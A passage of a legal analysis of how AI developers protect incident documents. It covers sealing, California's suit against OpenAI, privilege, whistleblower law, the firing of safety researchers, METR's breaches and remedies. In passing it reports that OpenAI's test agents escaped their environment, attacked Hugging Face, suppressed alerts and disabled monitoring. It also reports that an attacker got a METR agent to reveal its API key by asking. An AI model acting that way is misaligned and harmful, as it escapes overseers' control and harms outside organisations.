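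Once someone files a document in court, a developer that wants to keep it secret must persuade the judge to seal it, because the public has a right to see the material on which judges base their decisions. In Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu (2006), the Ninth Circuit required compelling reasons for sealing documents attached to motions that could decide a case. Protecting a trade secret can be a compelling reason, but the risk of embarrassment or further lawsuits is not enough by itself.

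California's state courts apply a similar test. A party that wants to file a document its opponent has marked confidential first lodges it provisionally under seal. The opponent then has ten days to ask the judge to keep it sealed. If the opponent misses the deadline, the clerk moves the document to the public file. In a lawsuit about the incident in the example report, a judge would probably seal the architecture details but not the incident account, since the case would be about those events.

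Redactions in court papers can also fail. In 2023, the public file in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Microsoft included a document from Sony, which was not a party to the case. Someone had blacked out figures in the document with a marker pen, but readers could still make out the budgets of two games in the scanned copy.

A defendant can win a lawsuit and still be worse off because of the evidence it produced. In 2026 Elon Musk took OpenAI to trial over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. The jury decided that he had sued too late (The Sacramento Bee, 2026). By then the evidence was public, and a coalition of more than 50 civic groups had used it to ask California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI on the restructuring (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition later asked him to compel OpenAI to produce more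 documents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has ruled on the claims.

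California had first tried to get documents by subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand at the end of September for information about cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". Some of these communications may have been notices to organisations that OpenAI's agents had affected. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes the state as accusing OpenAI of obstruction.

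California seems to have had few internal documents when it sued. The complaint's introduction quotes none. The introduction alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but doesn't identify those policies or the source of the allegation. Attorney General Rob Bonta also relies on material that OpenAI chose to publish. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cites the company's disclosure that agents working inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

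The most damaging new fact in the introduction came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta put the number in a public complaint. As IBTimes UK points out, these are incidents that the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. California law generally forbids officials to reveal what they learn from subpoenaed records, but lets them present it in court. A developer's answers to an investigator may appear in a lawsuit against it.

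OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports about the attack. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

If OpenAI did withhold documents from the investigation, it may only have delayed their release. The state can now request them in discovery, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses without good reason. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal records of the attack, so the state could subpoena their notes too. But OpenAI can now ask for a protective order, and the judge rather than the attorney general will decide what stays sealed.

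In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) also subpoenaed OpenAI for documents about the July attack, and at least eight states have sued the company over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. Lawyers in one case often ask for everything a company handed over in another, so the same internal report could be covered by several protective orders with different terms.

### Showing legal advice to a regulator

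A regulator's promise of confidentiality can preserve trade secret protection. But in most American courts, a company that voluntarily gives a regulator its lawyers' advice loses attorney-client privilege over that advice against everyone, even if the regulator promised to keep it confidential.

The Ninth Circuit adopted this rule in In re Pacific Pictures (2012), which arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff was a lawyer for the heirs of the character's creators. Another lawyer allegedly took documents from his files and sent them to DC Comics. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate and gave them the documents after they promised in writing not to pass them to private parties unless a law or court order required it. DC Comics then demanded everything he had given the prosecutors.

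The court ruled for DC Comics. It reasoned that privilege exists to encourage clients to be frank with their lawyers, whereas protecting disclosures to the government would encourage cooperation with investigators. The prosecutors' promise did not preserve the privilege, and neither did their subpoena, because Toberoff had asked for it and had not objected to producing the documents. A company is much more likely to keep the privilege if it objects and hands over a document only under a court order.

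The Eighth Circuit had taken the opposite view in Diversified Industries v. Meredith (1978). Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate whether it had bribed other companies' purchasing staff, and gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission under subpoena. The court held that Diversified had waived privilege only towards the commission, because a broader waiver would discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate them. That concern is sensible and also applies to AI incidents, but almost every other federal appeals court that has considered the rule has rejected it, so a developer in California can't rely on it.

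Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged information to its supervisors keeps the privilege against everyone else. AI developers have no comparable protection except the clause for cyber incident reports. If a developer sent California's attorney general its lawyers' memorandum on the incident in the example report, the victims could probably obtain it and use it against the developer. California courts reached a similar result in McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court (2004), where a company had shared its lawyers' internal investigation with federal authorities under confidentiality agreements.

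Ordinary legal advice would lose its privilege if a developer showed it to an evaluator, but the developer may have more freedom to share material that lawyers prepared for a lawsuit, which American law calls work product. In federal court, a company usually loses work-product protection only by giving the material to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one. In United States v. Deloitte LLP (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that Dow Chemical had not waived this protection by giving material to its auditor, Deloitte, which was expected to keep it confidential. By that reasoning, a developer could let an evaluator read a lawyer's analysis of pending litigation without waiving protection, if the evaluator had promised confidentiality.

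### What can employees report?

The main legal risks for an employee who takes a document to the authorities are being sued for revealing trade secrets and being fired. Different laws cover these risks.

18 U.S.C. 1833(b), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a lawsuit if they file it under seal. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, so an evaluator's employee could use it to report a developer. But it doesn't excuse breaking into a computer to get the document, and it may not cover reports of dangerous conduct that is legal.

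SB 53 protects a smaller group of employees from retaliation, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Its contracts can't prevent such disclosures either. An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

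Both laws depend on whom the employee tells.

| Recipient | Immunity from trade secret claims | Protection from retaliation under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Yes, for suspected violations of law | Yes |
| Federal officials, such as CAISI's staff | Yes, for suspected violations of law | Yes |
| The employee's own lawyer | Yes, for suspected violations of law | No |
| A manager, or a responsible colleague who can investigate | Rarely needed | Yes |
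| A private evaluator | Probably not | No |
| A journalist | No | No |

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has invited people with relevant information about OpenAI to contact his office (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A safety researcher at the company who did so would have considerable legal protection, but would have much less if they gave the same information to METR, an independent AI evaluator.

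### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. An earlier statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires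 Three Safety Researchers*, referred to information mishandled "outside established company procedures".

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it fired of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that researcher to disappear. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI began investigating after a September article about the design of its model Astra. That design reportedly makes the model's reasoning less visible to people.

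The researchers reject this explanation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR was my job." He believes he was actually fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In their joint letter, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

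Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have used a channel or shared a detail that OpenAI had not approved. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Without either, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

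A published list of forbidden subjects, like the one Anthropic has for METR, helps employees know what they can discuss with an evaluator, but someone could still misjudge whether a detail reveals a model's architecture.

### Is talking to an evaluator protected?

An employee who talks to a private evaluator mostly has to rely on the employer's permission. SB 53 does not list evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, and neither does California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports to government agencies and certain people inside the company. The three researchers might therefore have a stronger claim under these laws for concerns they raised with their managers than for anything they told METR.

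The federal immunity might cover some disclosures made through an evaluator, because it applies to disclosures made to officials "directly or indirectly". An employee could argue that giving an evaluator a document to pass on to the attorney general in confidence was an indirect disclosure. That argument would be risky if the evaluator only wanted the document for its own review. The immunity protects employees from trade secret claims but not from dismissal.

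There are good reasons to treat officials differently from evaluators. Officials answer to the public and often face legal penalties for leaking what they learn, while an evaluator may soon work for a competitor. But an evaluator is more likely than a state lawyer to understand a technical warning and to already have the evidence needed to check it. Lawmakers could protect good-faith disclosures to evaluators who already have the developer's permission to access its systems. The developer would already have vetted those evaluators and bound them to confidentiality, so the added risk to its secrets would be small. A developer could also promise this protection in its contracts without waiting for a law.

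### Theft and mistakes at the recipient

Each additional recipient of a document is another place it could be stolen from. METR (2026) has published an unusually detailed account of its two security incidents, one of which briefly made sensitive data accessible to outsiders.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app built largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the site and got an agent to give up the key it used to access AI models, simply by asking for it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR. METR did not notice at first because it was used to heavy traffic and odd error messages. The researcher had no access to confidential models or documents, which limited the damage.

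The May incident came closer to exposing developers' information. Attackers who seemed to want access to advanced models tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and scanned METR's public systems. At the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer would have let a visitor query unpublished evaluation data. The database holding that data was supposed to contain only material from public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive data. METR took the query system offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

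An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tested the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read anything private. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems and hired a head of security. Several AI companies saw METR's account before publication, and METR made minor wording changes in response.

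METR puts architectures, training methods and internal incidents in its most sensitive category. The exposed data came from the category below, which covers unpublished results and outputs from private models. The example report's test scores would therefore have been more likely than its architecture details to end up in that database. Because of this risk, a developer should ask an evaluator what happens to transcripts and scores, as well as where it stores finished reports. The developer should also require prompt notice of any exposure, even one that nobody seems to have exploited.

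Hackers also target courts. In August 2025 the federal judiciary announced that it was strengthening protection for sensitive filings after sophisticated attacks on its electronic case system. An order sealing a document from the public doesn't stop someone who has broken into the system from reading it.

### What can a developer recover afterwards?

If an evaluator breaks its agreement, the developer can sue for damages and ask a court to order the return of remaining copies and forbid further disclosure. It can also end the evaluator's access. A court order may still help if only one journalist or competitor has seen the document. Once many people have read it, damages are the main remedy left. A small nonprofit may be unable to pay them, so the developer could require it to carry insurance. But a payout would not make an embarrassing finding private again, and suing would draw more attention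 to it.

An employee probably couldn't pay large damages. Under federal trade secret law, a court can forbid a former employee to use or disclose a secret, but it can't stop them from taking a new job merely because of what they know. If the employee reported a suspected crime in confidence to an official, the developer can't recover trade secret damages. Dismissing the employee prevents further access but doesn't undo earlier disclosures.

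The First Amendment limits American developers' legal options against someone who publishes their documents. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public dispute, because he had played no part in the recording. The Court did not decide whether this protection extends to publishing trade secrets. In Ford Motor Co. v. Lane (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website's publisher from posting Ford's confidential documents, even though Ford had shown that he had probably broken trade secret law.

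California's Supreme Court was more receptive to such orders in DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner (2003). It held that a court could forbid people to post secret code for unlocking DVDs, since the code had little to do with public debate. A lower court then cancelled the order because so many people had already posted the code that it was no longer secret. A developer that acted within hours might therefore persuade a court to stop publication of its architecture details, but it would have little chance of suppressing the incident account. It could still send takedown notices against complete copies of the report.

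British courts grant injunctions over confidential information more readily, but they too may refuse once the information is public. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to stop newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, because readers could already buy the book abroad.

A developer can more easily stop a government from releasing a document than get a remedy afterwards. Once a trade secret is released, the developer may have a takings claim, but federal trade secret law gives it no claim over a government body's otherwise lawful activity. It almost certainly can't sue California for repeating the developer's answers in a complaint, because state law protects statements made in litigation. In Europe, it could seek compensation from the Commission for a sufficiently serious breach of confidentiality, but would have to prove that the breach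 caused it a loss. If the breach revealed architecture details, the developer could point to the cost of the research that a rival no longer has to do. If it revealed the incident account, the developer might have to show that customers left because of the disclosure rather than the incident itself.
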